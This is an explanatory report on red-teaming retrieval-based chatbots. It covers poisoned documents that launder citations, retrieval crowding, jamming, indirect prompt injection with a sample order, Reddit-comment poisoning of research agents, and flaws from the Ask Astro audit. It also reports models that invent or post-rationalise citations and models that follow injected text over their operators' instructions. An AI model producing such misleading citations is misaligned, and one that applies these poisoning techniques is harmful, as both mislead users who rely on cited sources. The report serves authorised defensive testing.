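# Red-teaming chatbots that retrieve and cite documents: misleading citations, crowded-out sources and rate limits that fail

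## How a chatbot retrieves, answers and cites, and where it can be attacked

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer from them. The term dates from a 2020 paper, and the method is now common in public chatbots. It lets a chatbot use information newer than the model's training data, or information that only the chatbot's operator holds. It also lets the chatbot cite its sources, so readers can check its answers.

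This design also lets outsiders attack the chatbot. Anyone who can add a text to the document collection can supply material that the model may read, and anyone who can ask a question can make the operator pay for an answer. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find failures before others do. In a chatbot that retrieves and cites, three weaknesses need separate tests. First, an attacker can add a document to the collection or to the web to change the answers, and this planted document can make the citations misleading. Second, planted documents can displace relevant ones or keep them from influencing the answer. Third, limits on use can fail, so that the service runs out of money or capacity.

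### From a question to five passages

In an invented example, a town's website has a chatbot that searches the council's pages, the minutes of council meetings and the pages of some local associations. A resident asks how much a resident parking permit costs.

Before the resident types anything, a program cuts every document into passages, often about a paragraph long. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The passages and their embeddings form the index, which the chatbot searches. When the resident asks a question, the same model turns it into an embedding, and the search program looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest to it.

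The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one draws them as arrows. For a question q and a passage p, each with n numbers, it is

cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (√(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(p₁² + … + pₙ²))

Dividing by the lengths of the two arrows gives a result between −1 and 1 that depends only on their directions. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. A question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For the same question, a passage at (4, −3) gives 0.

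The search program ranks the passages by this score and keeps the best k of them, the top-k. The town has set k to 5. For the permit question the (invented) scores are:

| Rank | Passage | Content | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: council fees page | A resident permit costs 60 euros a year | 0.91 |
| 2 | B: council parking guide | Who qualifies for a resident permit | 0.86 |
| 3 | C: council minutes | The council sets the resident permit fee at 60 euros | 0.82 |
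| 4 | D: neighbourhood association page | How to apply, and how long it takes | 0.77 |
| 5 | E: council page on visitors | A visitor permit costs 4 euros a day | 0.71 |
| 6 | F: council page on bicycles | Where to park a bicycle | 0.58 |

Passages A to E go to the model. Passage F does not, and for this question it might as well not exist.

Similarity does not depend on truth. A page that gave the fee as 90 euros would score about as close to the question as the page that gives it as 60, and a page worded like the question would score even closer. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, planted false statements in an AI agent's stored memory and found that phrasing them like the expected question raised their similarity by 0.32. In the town's table, a gain of that size would lift the bicycle page from sixth place to just below the top score.

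Some chatbots search by keyword instead of by embedding, scoring passages by the words they share with the question (BM25 is a common formula). Others combine the two methods or re-rank the results with another model. A tester needs to know which of these the chatbot uses, because it determines how a planted document must be written to be retrieved.

### From five passages to an answer

The system now builds the prompt, the text that the model will continue. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the prompt and the model's response to it as r = G(i ⊕ Dₖ ⊕ q). Here i is the operator's instruction, Dₖ the k retrieved documents, q the question, G the language model and r its response; ⊕ stands for a template that joins the parts into one text. In the town's case, the instruction would be to answer only from the five passages, end each sentence with the label of its source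 passage, and say so when the passages do not contain the answer.

The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time: "A resident parking permit costs 60 euros a year (A)." Automatic checks called guardrails may screen the question before the search, and others may screen the answer once it is written. These checks can block either one. Finally, the website turns the label A into a link to the council's fees page and shows the resident the answer.

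An and colleagues found that models told to use only the retrieved passages frequently added knowledge of their own. They also put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, none newer than 2024, with and without five retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs. Unsafe answers from one model, Llama-3-8B, rose from 0.3% to 9.2% with the paragraphs, although about 95% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer. A model that passes safety tests on its own may therefore still fail them as part of a chatbot, so the tests need to cover the assembled system.

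The other is the guardrails. Many of them look for abuse, dangerous requests or personal data, and a polite answer that gives the wrong parking fee contains none of these. Retrieved text can also change a guardrail's verdict. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by She and colleagues that adding harmless retrieved documents flipped the verdicts of Llama Guard, a widely used guardrail model, in roughly 8–11% of cases.

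### Where the citation marker comes from

In most chatbots that cite documents, the label after a sentence is not a record of where the sentence came from, though readers tend to take it as one. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) describes the dominant design, in which the model generates the label as an ordinary token, just as it generates the words around it, and the system then maps the label to a source. After writing "60 euros a year", the model picks a likely next token, which might be the label A, the label C or a full stop. No part of the software looks up which passage the number 60 came from.

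A chatbot can also draft its answer first and attach citations afterwards. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares this design with citing in the same pass as the answer, and finds that both trade off how many claims carry a citation against how many of the citations are right. A citation added later can still point to a source that the claim did not come from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls sources found by a separate search after the answer unfaithful by design, since that search had no part in writing it. A few methods try to trace sources from signals inside the model, such as its attention patterns, but *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that this second stage requires extra computation.

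Wallat and colleagues distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if the document was also among those retrieved and influenced the statement. Suppose the town's model learned the 60-euro fee from its training data, used that to write the answer, and then attached label A because passage A matched. The citation would be correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalization. It does no harm to this resident, but it means that the label can change without the answer changing.

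Khan and Bhuyan (2026) show in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* that copying a few words of a model's answer into another passage can make the model cite that passage instead. They gave a model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in a Batman film. It answered correctly and cited the article on the actor, Heath Ledger. They then added four words of that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode, which mentioned neither the actor nor the film, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the passage with the pasted words for between 9% and 15% of cited claims; on a fourth set, drawn from web text, it moved for 2.9%. Wallat and colleagues had earlier reported up to 57%, but they used a different and much larger model and had no control run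 to measure how often it would have cited that passage anyway. The lower figures are the better guide, though they come from one model of 7 billion parameters and one prompt. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it is arguably doing as instructed.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026) conclude in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that citing can run alongside answering as a separate process. They swapped internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one, to see which parts of the network determine whether a citation appears. Shallow cues had a strong influence, above all whether the same name occurred in both the document and the question. The network's internal state at the point where it produced the answer was not among the strongest influences. They tested only one small model on short factual questions,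 and they studied whether it cites, not which of several passages it cites. Guo found that a passage's position affects whether it is cited, even without an attacker. With three sources in the prompt, one model cited the first in 6% of its answers and the second in 25%.

Citations still have some value, since most of the claims that Khan and Bhuyan tested kept their citation. But the mechanism doesn't guarantee that a marker names the source that determined the claim, and an attacker can exploit this.

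### Where the three weaknesses sit

Suppose an attacker gets a page into the town's index that gives the fee as 90 euros, and the page scores 0.80. It takes fourth place, D moves to fifth, and E drops out. Passages A and C, which have the right fee, are still in the prompt. If the model still writes "90 euros a year (A)", the resident sees a false figure attributed to the council's fees page. This is citation laundering, which Guo has produced in experiments with several models. In a simpler version, the model correctly cites the planted page, and the resident trusts that page because the town's chatbot cited it. In both versions, the planted page enters through the index, but the harm occurs when the model writes its answer.

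Crowding happens one step earlier, in the ranking, where only the top five passages go into the prompt. Three planted passages that score above 0.82 push the minutes (C) down to sixth and out of the prompt. To remove the fees page as well, the attacker needs five planted passages that score above 0.91. The prompt then contains no correct evidence, so even a perfectly careful model could not answer from the passages.

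An attacker can also make the model decline to answer without changing the ranking of A and C. This is called jamming, and it is hard to spot because declining is normal behaviour. Even without an attack, the unmodified base model that Khan and Bhuyan tested said it did not know the answer to between 17% and 37% of questions, depending on the question set.

An attacker can exploit the remaining weakness without planting a document, by flooding the chatbot with questions. For each question, the town's system has to compute an embedding, run a search, process a prompt with five passages, generate an answer and run perhaps two or three guardrail checks. Rate limits, which cap how much one user or the whole service may use in a period, have to stop a flood before most of that work starts. They also have to account for some questions requiring far more work than others.

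### Names in research and in security catalogues

This report uses "citation injection" to mean using a planted document to make an answer's citations mislead, and "retrieval crowding" to mean filling the top-k places so that relevant passages no longer reach the model. Both are descriptive labels. Earlier work usually uses the terms "knowledge poisoning", "knowledge corruption" (as in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, 2025) or "corpus poisoning", which cover planted documents that change an answer whether or not they displace anything. The standard reference is PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, an attack in which a few crafted passages lead the model to an answer the attacker has chosen. "Jamming", however, is an established term, from work by Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov.

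Security teams more often work from catalogues. The American non-profit MITRE maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a list of attack techniques against AI systems. Its Citations entry (AML.T0067.000 in release 2026.07) covers three variants: a wrong citation, an invented one, and a correct citation to data that the attacker supplied. The broader entry above it describes attackers using prompts to manipulate parts of a response. That description is too narrow, because Guo's attack works without any instruction to the model. RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) covers planted documents in general.

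The other common list is the Top 10 for large language model applications from OWASP, a non-profit for software security. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 edition, which puts prompt injection first and includes "vector and embedding weaknesses" and "unbounded consumption". *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026 what's new*, from the security vendor Invicti, reports that unbounded consumption has risen from tenth place to sixth and that its text now centres on cost asymmetry, meaning that a request that is cheap to send can be expensive to answer. The embeddings entry fell from eighth to ninth with its scope unchanged. Security Boulevard's *LLM vector and embedding risks and how to defend against them* (2025) describes that scope as manipulation of the embedding space that leads to poisoned data, altered behaviour or leaks. None of the ten headings is about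 citations, so a test plan that follows only the OWASP list could miss citation problems.

### Documents that give orders and documents that state falsehoods

The attacker who wants the chatbot to say 90 euros can write a page with a sentence telling the model to give that fee, or an ordinary page about parking that states the wrong fee.

The page with the order is an indirect prompt injection: instructions in retrieved text that the model follows as if its operator had given them. It can work because the template joins the operator's instruction, the passages and the question into a single text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions to follow. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) adds that a guardrail that inspects only the user's question misses the order, and that one such document can affect every user whose question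 retrieves it. The order can also be hidden from people. Rai cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses in which Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, roughly 70% of them in parts of the page that a browser does not display.

Orders have a recognisable form that a program can look for, although context matters. Rai's example is the sentence "Delete all previous output", which is harmless in the manual of a disk utility but suspicious in a news story. Rai trained a small model to read the question and the retrieved text together and flag instructions that do not fit. In a held-out test on artificial examples, produced by the same process as the training data, it caught 99.4% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the harmless texts. It caught almost none of the false passages from PoisonedRAG, which are fluent and contain no orders.

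Karunanidhi got the same result from a different system. The four-stage filter on the agent's memory detected 83.2% of indirect prompt injections but refused none of 360 plainly worded false statements, such as that a user had 15 playlists when the real number was 20. These statements made up 1.2% of the stored text and cut the agent's accuracy on a standard memory test from 85% to 30%. The size of the drop may not carry over to a chatbot like the town's, because an agent's memory is not a public document index and the statements were written to match the test questions.

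The reason for the zero does carry over. Nothing in the wording of "a permit costs 90 euros" sets it apart from "a permit costs 60 euros", so a filter that reads only the passage would have to know the fee already to flag the false one. Karunanidhi takes this as a limit on screening text by its content, whichever detector one uses, and the argument is hard to fault. Information from outside the passage can help, such as who published it or what other sources say. Planted documents that give orders and planted documents that state false facts both belong in the test set, with separate scores, because a chatbot can block every order and still repeat every false fee.

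## Deciding what to test: who can add documents and who can ask questions

A tester chooses which documents to plant based on who could plant them in a real attack. The tester therefore starts with a threat model, a written account of who might attack the chatbot, what they can do and what they want. For a chatbot that retrieves and cites documents, the threat model lists who can write to the index, who can ask questions, what each of them could gain, and which failures would do harm.

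The writers include the staff who publish the listed pages and anyone whose words those pages reproduce, such as a resident whose letter the town clerk prints in the minutes. Whoever runs the program that copies documents into the index is also a writer. If the chatbot stores files that users upload, those users are writers too. For each writer, the tester notes how many documents that person can add, whether anyone reviews them, how soon they reach the index, and whether deleting the original also deletes the indexed copy.

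Questions may come from members of the public, staff or other companies' programs. The tester notes whether each must log in and how many questions each can send. An attacker who can both add documents and ask questions is especially dangerous, because they can check whether a planted document works and rewrite it until it does.

An attacker's gain and a victim's loss can differ greatly. A prankster who plants a fake emergency number gets a laugh, while a resident who dials it may lose critical minutes. It makes sense to rank failures by the harm they do, and to use the list of attackers' gains only to judge how likely someone is to try.

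### Closed, partly open and open collections

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, answers only from a closed collection of official guidance. An outsider could plant a document only by taking over a publisher's account or getting a false statement into the guidance itself. Sending questions is far easier, so the limits on use matter most for a closed collection. One test with a false official page is still worthwhile, because readers would have little reason to doubt the page.

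Stampy, the chatbot on the AI safety question-and-answer site AISafety.info, has a partly open collection. It draws on forum posts, blogs and papers by outsiders, so the operator chooses the sources but not every text in them. Misleading citations matter most in such a collection, since a single text can be enough to cause one, and that text gains credibility because the site selected its source. Crowding out other sources takes several texts on the same question, though three or four may be enough on a specialised subject with few relevant passages.

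A chatbot that searches the web has an open collection. Misleading citations are again the first thing to test, because the known incidents involve them. Crowding is also a more serious threat than elsewhere, because nothing limits how many pages an attacker can publish. Each question also tends to cost more to answer, because the chatbot may run many searches.

A tester can run the test questions and sort the cited pages by publisher, since nobody can list every writer on the web. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) applies this method to politics. It combined 33 question templates with 13 parties, three user profiles and three AI search systems to produce 3,861 answers.

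Operators can misjudge which kind of collection they have. If the town adds a feed of comments from one association's website, everyone who can comment there can write to the index.

### A false page on an empty subject

In 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. The article described an invented contest in South Dakota and ranked Germain first. As he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, Google's AI answers and ChatGPT repeated the claim within 24 hours. He wrote a second article about traffic police who excel at Hula-Hooping. When the interviewer searched for the subject during the recording, Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results) named two of the invented officers.

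The subject, hot-dog-eating journalists, made this easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed almost no searches for it. People also had little reason to write about it. A question that few pages address is called a data void.

Data voids, which are subjects that no genuine page covers, are dangerous because top-k search returns k passages however poorly they match the question, unless the operator has set a minimum score. A planted page on such a subject becomes the only relevant evidence without having to outrank anything, whereas one about the town's parking permits would have to compete with five genuine passages.

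Closed and partly open collections have voids too. The town's index might hold one passage about keeping bees on an allotment, or none. To find these voids, a tester can count the passages that score above a threshold, such as 0.75, for each question in the test set. The permit question has four such passages. The tester should group questions with one or none separately, because an average over all questions would hide their results.

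Germain's experiment is an anecdote, with no count of how often he asked or how often the answer was right. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a similar article naming herself champion of a later contest, but the AI answer still named Germain. He attributes this to other pages that had by then repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, a correction that repeats a false claim can help that claim rank higher.

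### Short comments on busy pages

Companies have a commercial reason to try the same thing. Generative engine optimisation (GEO), the successor to search engine optimisation, means writing online content so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve, summarise or cite it. Much of it is ordinary marketing. Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44% of cases, cited a company's own list that ranked the company first. The threat model should therefore include businesses that don't see themselves as attackers.

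Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied subjects that many web pages cover. They used three open-source research agents, which split a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. Their 176 questions covered 11 topics, such as antivirus software, brunch and how to cancel an internet contract. Between 17% and 23% of the web addresses the agents retrieved were on platforms where users write the content, and more than half of these were on Reddit.

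The same pages also kept coming back. Zhang and colleagues measure this as recurrence:

recurrence of a page = questions for which the system retrieves the page / all questions on the topic

A tester with access to a chatbot's retrieval logs can calculate a page's recurrence, which is the share of test questions for which the page ranks among the top results. If an association's page reaches the top five for 26 of the town's 40 test questions about parking, its recurrence is 0.65. High-recurrence pages that outsiders can edit are the ones to test first, since a change to one page can affect many answers.

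For each agent and topic, the researchers picked the user-written page that recurred most. The search engine returned a short extract from that page, typically 25 words, and the researchers added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business. A program inserted these words as the extract passed from the search engine to the agent, so nothing false appeared on the web. The overall success rate is how often the search returned the altered page multiplied by how often the report then named the product.

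| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report named the product, when the page was returned | Report named the product, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Press accounts such as Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* (2026) quote 38–51%, the range in the middle column. Over all runs, the attack succeeded in 22–37%, which is still high for one sentence on one page.

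These figures assume that the search engine would choose the attacker's sentence for its short extract, which it might not. To avoid this assumption, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, on three pages per topic. The reports named the product in 18–31% of all runs. Success also varied by subject. When the search returned the altered page, an invented roadside-assistance service got into 45–100% of reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency got into 0–30%.

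All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers chose topics on which people often rely on community advice. They did not test whether moderators would have removed the comments. They also could not attack commercial products without publishing falsehoods, so they only counted those products' citations. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-written pages, while OpenAI's Deep Research took 0.4% (3 of 748). Because the gap is so wide, testers have to measure each product's exposure separately.

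A test set needs two kinds of question. Germain's method of adding a new page works well on questions that no existing page covers, while adding a comment to a popular page works well on questions for which the search already returns that page.

### Fraudsters, pranksters and the companies' replies

Some attackers want money. In September 2026 the security company Vigilance Security described a campaign it calls Dark Sourcery, in which criminals publish false customer-support contacts for chatbots to find. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*, thousands of new posts appear every day on social media and on government and university websites. The phone numbers contain emojis and unusual characters that get them past filters but that AI systems can still read. A customer who asks a chatbot how to cancel a flight may then call a fake support centre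 that charges far more than the airline. Gizmodo covered an earlier report by another security company, Aurascape, on the same kind of fraud.

Vigilance counts 374 targeted brands, including Lufthansa, Airbnb and several large banks. The number comes from the company's own detection system, and IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* cautions that it is not an independent census and that the campaign's full extent is unknown. The case is good evidence that criminals use the method but only weak evidence of how often it works, because a count of brands doesn't measure how often a chatbot repeated a false number or how many people called one.

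Other attackers don't want money, and a threat model that lists only people with something to sell would leave them out. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to feeding falsehoods to AI systems. Groups like this once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary.

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. When the Dark Sourcery researchers reported their findings, however, Google classed misleading AI answers as out of scope for its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as not reproducible because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. That is a poor reason to dismiss a report, since an attack that works one time in four will still reach many people on a popular service.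 It makes more sense to repeat the question and measure how often the attack works.

Until May 2026, Google's spam policy defined spam as tricks that deceive users or push content up the search rankings. The definition now also includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Search Engine Land notes that Google may take action against sites that use such tactics. But PPC Land (2026), which dates the change to 15 May, stresses that it added no new rules. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google called the change a clarification of rules it already enforced. In October Google updated its advice to website owners on spam by users. *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the advice now mentions tools that let users publish shared pages, generated content or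 web apps.

None of this shows that the answers have become safer. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites Zhang and colleagues' work as a reason enforcement at the source is difficult. A planted 13-word comment sits among honest comments on a genuine page, so penalizing the whole page would penalize them too. An operator whose chatbot searches the web has to assume that some planted text will get through.

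### What reading the code adds

Questions to a chatbot reveal only what its answers show. In 2024 the security company Trail of Bits read the source code of Ask Astro, a chatbot that answers technical questions about the data-processing software Apache Airflow and the products of a company called Astronomer. Its collection is partly open. Official documentation sits beside Stack Overflow threads, code that users submit and discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* lists four findings:

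| Finding | Severity | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted posts stay in the index | High | No step removes a document after its source disappears | No code change named; the auditors recommend automatic deletion and human review |
| Users can forge discussions | Low | Faulty text clean-up, and a template that does not reliably separate documents | Change to Ask Astro's code |
| A question can retrieve documents from a second collection | Medium | The database's client library mishandles some quotation marks | Change to the library |
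| A question can trigger excessive output | Low | Users can manipulate the prompt that rewords their question | No code change named; the auditors recommend rate limits, which Astronomer said it uses |

The most severe finding is that a missing procedure lets false text stay in Ask Astro's index after its source is deleted. Ask Astro copies its sources at regular intervals, so an attacker who knows the schedule can post a false discussion just before a copy and delete it just afterwards. The forum's moderators then have nothing to find, but the chatbot goes on using the text. Someone who only asked questions would see normal answers until an attack, and even then could not trace a wrong answer to the deleted page.

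The forged discussions could defeat even a sensible defence, such as telling the system to trust statements by Astronomer's staff over those by strangers. Ask Astro joined each GitHub discussion and its comments into one text that included the authors' names. A stranger could write a comment that imitated this layout. To the model, the comment would look like a separate discussion in which staff members made the false claim.

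The database flaw falls outside the three weaknesses in this report, and it does harm only if the operator keeps private documents in the same database as the public ones. The public chatbot's answers would not reveal whether the operator does this. The excessive output belongs in the rate-limit tests. Ask Astro reworded questions with a cheap model, so the direct cost was small. But if the cheap model and the main one shared an account key, excessive output from the cheap model could use up the shared limit and shut down the whole service.

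Trail of Bits attributes the deletion problem mainly to Ask Astro being a demonstration project, which wouldn't be expected to have a full moderation process. But other developers use the project as a template, so the same gap may exist in chatbots that do need one. The audit did not measure how often the chatbot's answers would have reflected a planted text. Measuring that requires asking the chatbot questions, so a thorough test includes both an audit and questions.

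### A scope table for the town's chatbot

The scope table turns the four lists into a plan. The example below is for the invented town from the previous section, where eight associations supply pages to the index, the chatbot needs no login, and each internet address can send 20 questions an hour.

| Who | What they can add | What they can ask | Possible gain | Worst likely harm | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
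| Council web editors | Any council page | 20 questions an hour | Little, but a thief could use their accounts | A false rule under the council's name | One false council page; low priority |
| Residents who write to the council | Letters that the clerk prints in the minutes | 20 questions an hour | Support for their side in a dispute | An opinion cited as a council decision | Misleading citations; high priority |
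| Association volunteers | Their own pages, without review | 20 questions an hour | Members, donations, customers | A wrong fee or deadline that costs residents money | Misleading citations and crowding; high priority |
| Visitors to the associations' websites | Comments below event pages | 20 questions an hour | Advertising or fraud | A resident calls a false support number | Misleading citations and jamming; high priority |
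| People with many internet addresses | Nothing | 20 questions an hour from each address | Free use of a language model, or disruption | No service during a flood, or a month's budget gone in a night | Rate limits; high priority |
| The company that runs the index | Anything | No limit | Little | Private documents in public answers | Code and contract review |

Several rows came from asking how text reaches a page, and a list of websites would not have revealed them. The council considers its minutes an official source, and the indexing program treats them as one, but residents write part of them. The visitors' comments are a similar case. The simplest repair may be to leave comments and letters out of the index, and those tests would then check that the exclusion works.

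"High priority" here means that access is easy and the harm would be serious. The web editors could do great damage, but an outsider would first have to steal an editor's account, and the council's ordinary security work covers account theft. The table should also record what the test leaves out and who agreed to leave it out, so that a later reader doesn't mistake an untested row for a safe one.

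### Rules for a responsible test

The tester first needs written permission from the chatbot's owner. The permission should name the systems, the dates, the maximum number of requests and a person who can stop the test at any hour. Other companies usually supply the language model and the servers, and a rate-limit test puts load on them too, so the owner has to check what their terms allow. Because of the Ask Astro finding about shared limits, the test should also have its own account key and spending cap.

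Planted documents belong in a private copy of the index that has the same passages, embedding model, value of k and prompt template as the live chatbot. Otherwise the results may not carry over. For a chatbot that searches the web, the tester can alter search results before they reach the model, as Zhang and colleagues did. Their false text had an effect only if the search had found the page by itself, which kept the test realistic. Germain instead published on the live web. That gave him evidence about commercial products that Zhang and colleagues could not get, but strangers who searched for the same subjects could receive his false claims as fact.

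The false facts should be harmless. Zhang and colleagues, for example, promoted a restaurant and a dating app that do not exist. Invented names are also easy to count, because they should appear in an answer only if the attack worked, and in those experiments they never appeared otherwise. But no genuine page contradicts them, so they test only how the chatbot handles a data void. The town also needs to test false statements that conflict with real ones, such as a permit fee of 90 euros instead of 60. These are safe only in the private copy.

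When the test ends, the tester removes all planted documents and then searches the index directly to confirm that they are gone, because the Ask Astro audit showed that deleting the originals is not enough. The tester also checks caches and backups. Removal may be impossible on the open web, where Dark Sourcery found that archived copies of deleted posts continued to feed AI answers.

Testers disclose their findings first to the chatbot's owner, with an agreed date for any publication, and also to whoever maintains a faulty component. Trail of Bits reported the quotation-mark flaw to the developers of the database library, and their fix helped every project that used it. OpenAI's reply to the Dark Sourcery researchers suggests that a report should include the exact question, the time, the chatbot version, how many times the tester asked and how many answers were wrong. The published version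 can leave out working attack text. Platforms whose pages an attacker could use should also hear about the results. After an early draft by Zhang and colleagues attracted press coverage, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements recognised that they were already under attack and changed their rules.

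## Testing whether a planted document can produce misleading citations

A citation can mislead a reader in four ways. The source may not exist, or it may exist but not support the claim. It may support the claim only because an attacker wrote the source. Or the model may repeat a false claim because the source looks official. Chatbots also invent sources and misread real ones without any attack, so a tester has to tell these failures apart and measure how often they occur before planting a document.

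### Recognising the four failures

An invented source is easy to catch in a chatbot with its own index. The tester compares the labels in the answer with the passages the search returned. If the town's chatbot cites passage F when only A to E went to the model, the model made up the citation.

A dead link on the open web proves less, because genuine pages disappear too. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They counted a link as stale if the archive held a copy of the page and as invented if it held none. The archive is incomplete, so this method can mistake a genuine page for an invented one.

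An AI system can cite an invented source for a true claim. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that write financial research, describes a report that gave the correct price of a takeover, $35 billion, but linked to a page that had never existed. Checking only the price would not have revealed the false citation.

Someone has to open and read a genuine source to find that it doesn't support the claim. In another example from *Deep FinResearch Bench*, a report said that the British competition authority had closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024. It cited the authority's own page on the case, which gives the date as 3 November. Citation laundering is a special case of this failure, in which the unsupported claim comes from a planted document. Reading the cited page shows that it doesn't support the claim, but not where the claim came from.

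A planted source that the model cites faithfully passes these checks, because the page exists and contains the claim. Testers can recognise their own planted page by a name or number that appears nowhere else, but outside a test someone has to find out who published the page. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes a network of 37 websites, ten of which posed as local news outlets and each promoted one candidate for Congress. NPR asked ChatGPT 37 questions about the elections, and it cited the network in 19 of its answers. Google's Gemini never cited the network, though it declined to answer seven of the questions. The articles linked to voting records and mainstream news, so checking their claims one by one might not have exposed the network, but registration records showed that 36 of the 37 addresses had been registered within eight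 minutes.

A model places undue trust in official-looking labels if it accepts the same false statement more often when one is attached. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested this by adding a note to trivia questions saying that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. With the note added, seven of eight models gave wrong answers to between 45% and 88% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. The models followed the note more often when its label sounded more authoritative.

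Some preference for official sources is sensible. The town's chatbot should trust the council's page on parking fees over a volunteer's, but it fails if the volunteer can gain the same trust by labelling their page official. MITRE's *Citations* entry doesn't cover undue trust, although Guo says it does, so a test plan copied from that entry would omit this failure.

### How often citations fail without an attacker

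In March 2025 Columbia Journalism Review published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a test of eight AI search tools by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers gave each tool an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. This made 1,600 queries in all. They chose excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results, so the task was easy for an ordinary search engine.

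The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. In 200 queries, Grok 3 produced 154 citations that led to error pages. DeepSeek credited the excerpt to the wrong source 115 times out of 200. The tools rarely qualified their answers. ChatGPT, for example, misidentified 134 articles but signalled uncertainty in only 15 of its 200 answers.

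This is strong evidence that the tools of early 2025 invented and confused sources, but it is a poor baseline for a chatbot today because the researchers asked each question only once, few people use a chatbot to identify an excerpt, and the companies have since replaced the models.

Newer studies find that most links work but the cited pages often don't support the claims. Rao and colleagues found that ten models and research agents invented 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models use web search to write reports on research questions, then compared each claim with the page cited for it. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

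More searching made citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and the sources were still on topic.

The method may exaggerate the problem somewhat. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every preceding uncited sentence, including sentences the citation may not have been meant to cover. A language model also did the judging, although people reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts. But *DeepTRACE* (2025), a separate audit of AI search and research systems, reported a similar range, with citation accuracy of 40% to 80% for the research systems.

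Tests on news give comparable results. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists judged more than 3,000 answers. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* says 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* describes an experiment in which the journalism professor Jean-Hugues Roy asked seven chatbots for the day's news every day for a month. Of the 839 URLs they supplied, 311 led to an actual article, and only 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary.

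The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that the company Forum AI found the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. Forum AI used its own model as the judge, and the article gives no figure for this finding.

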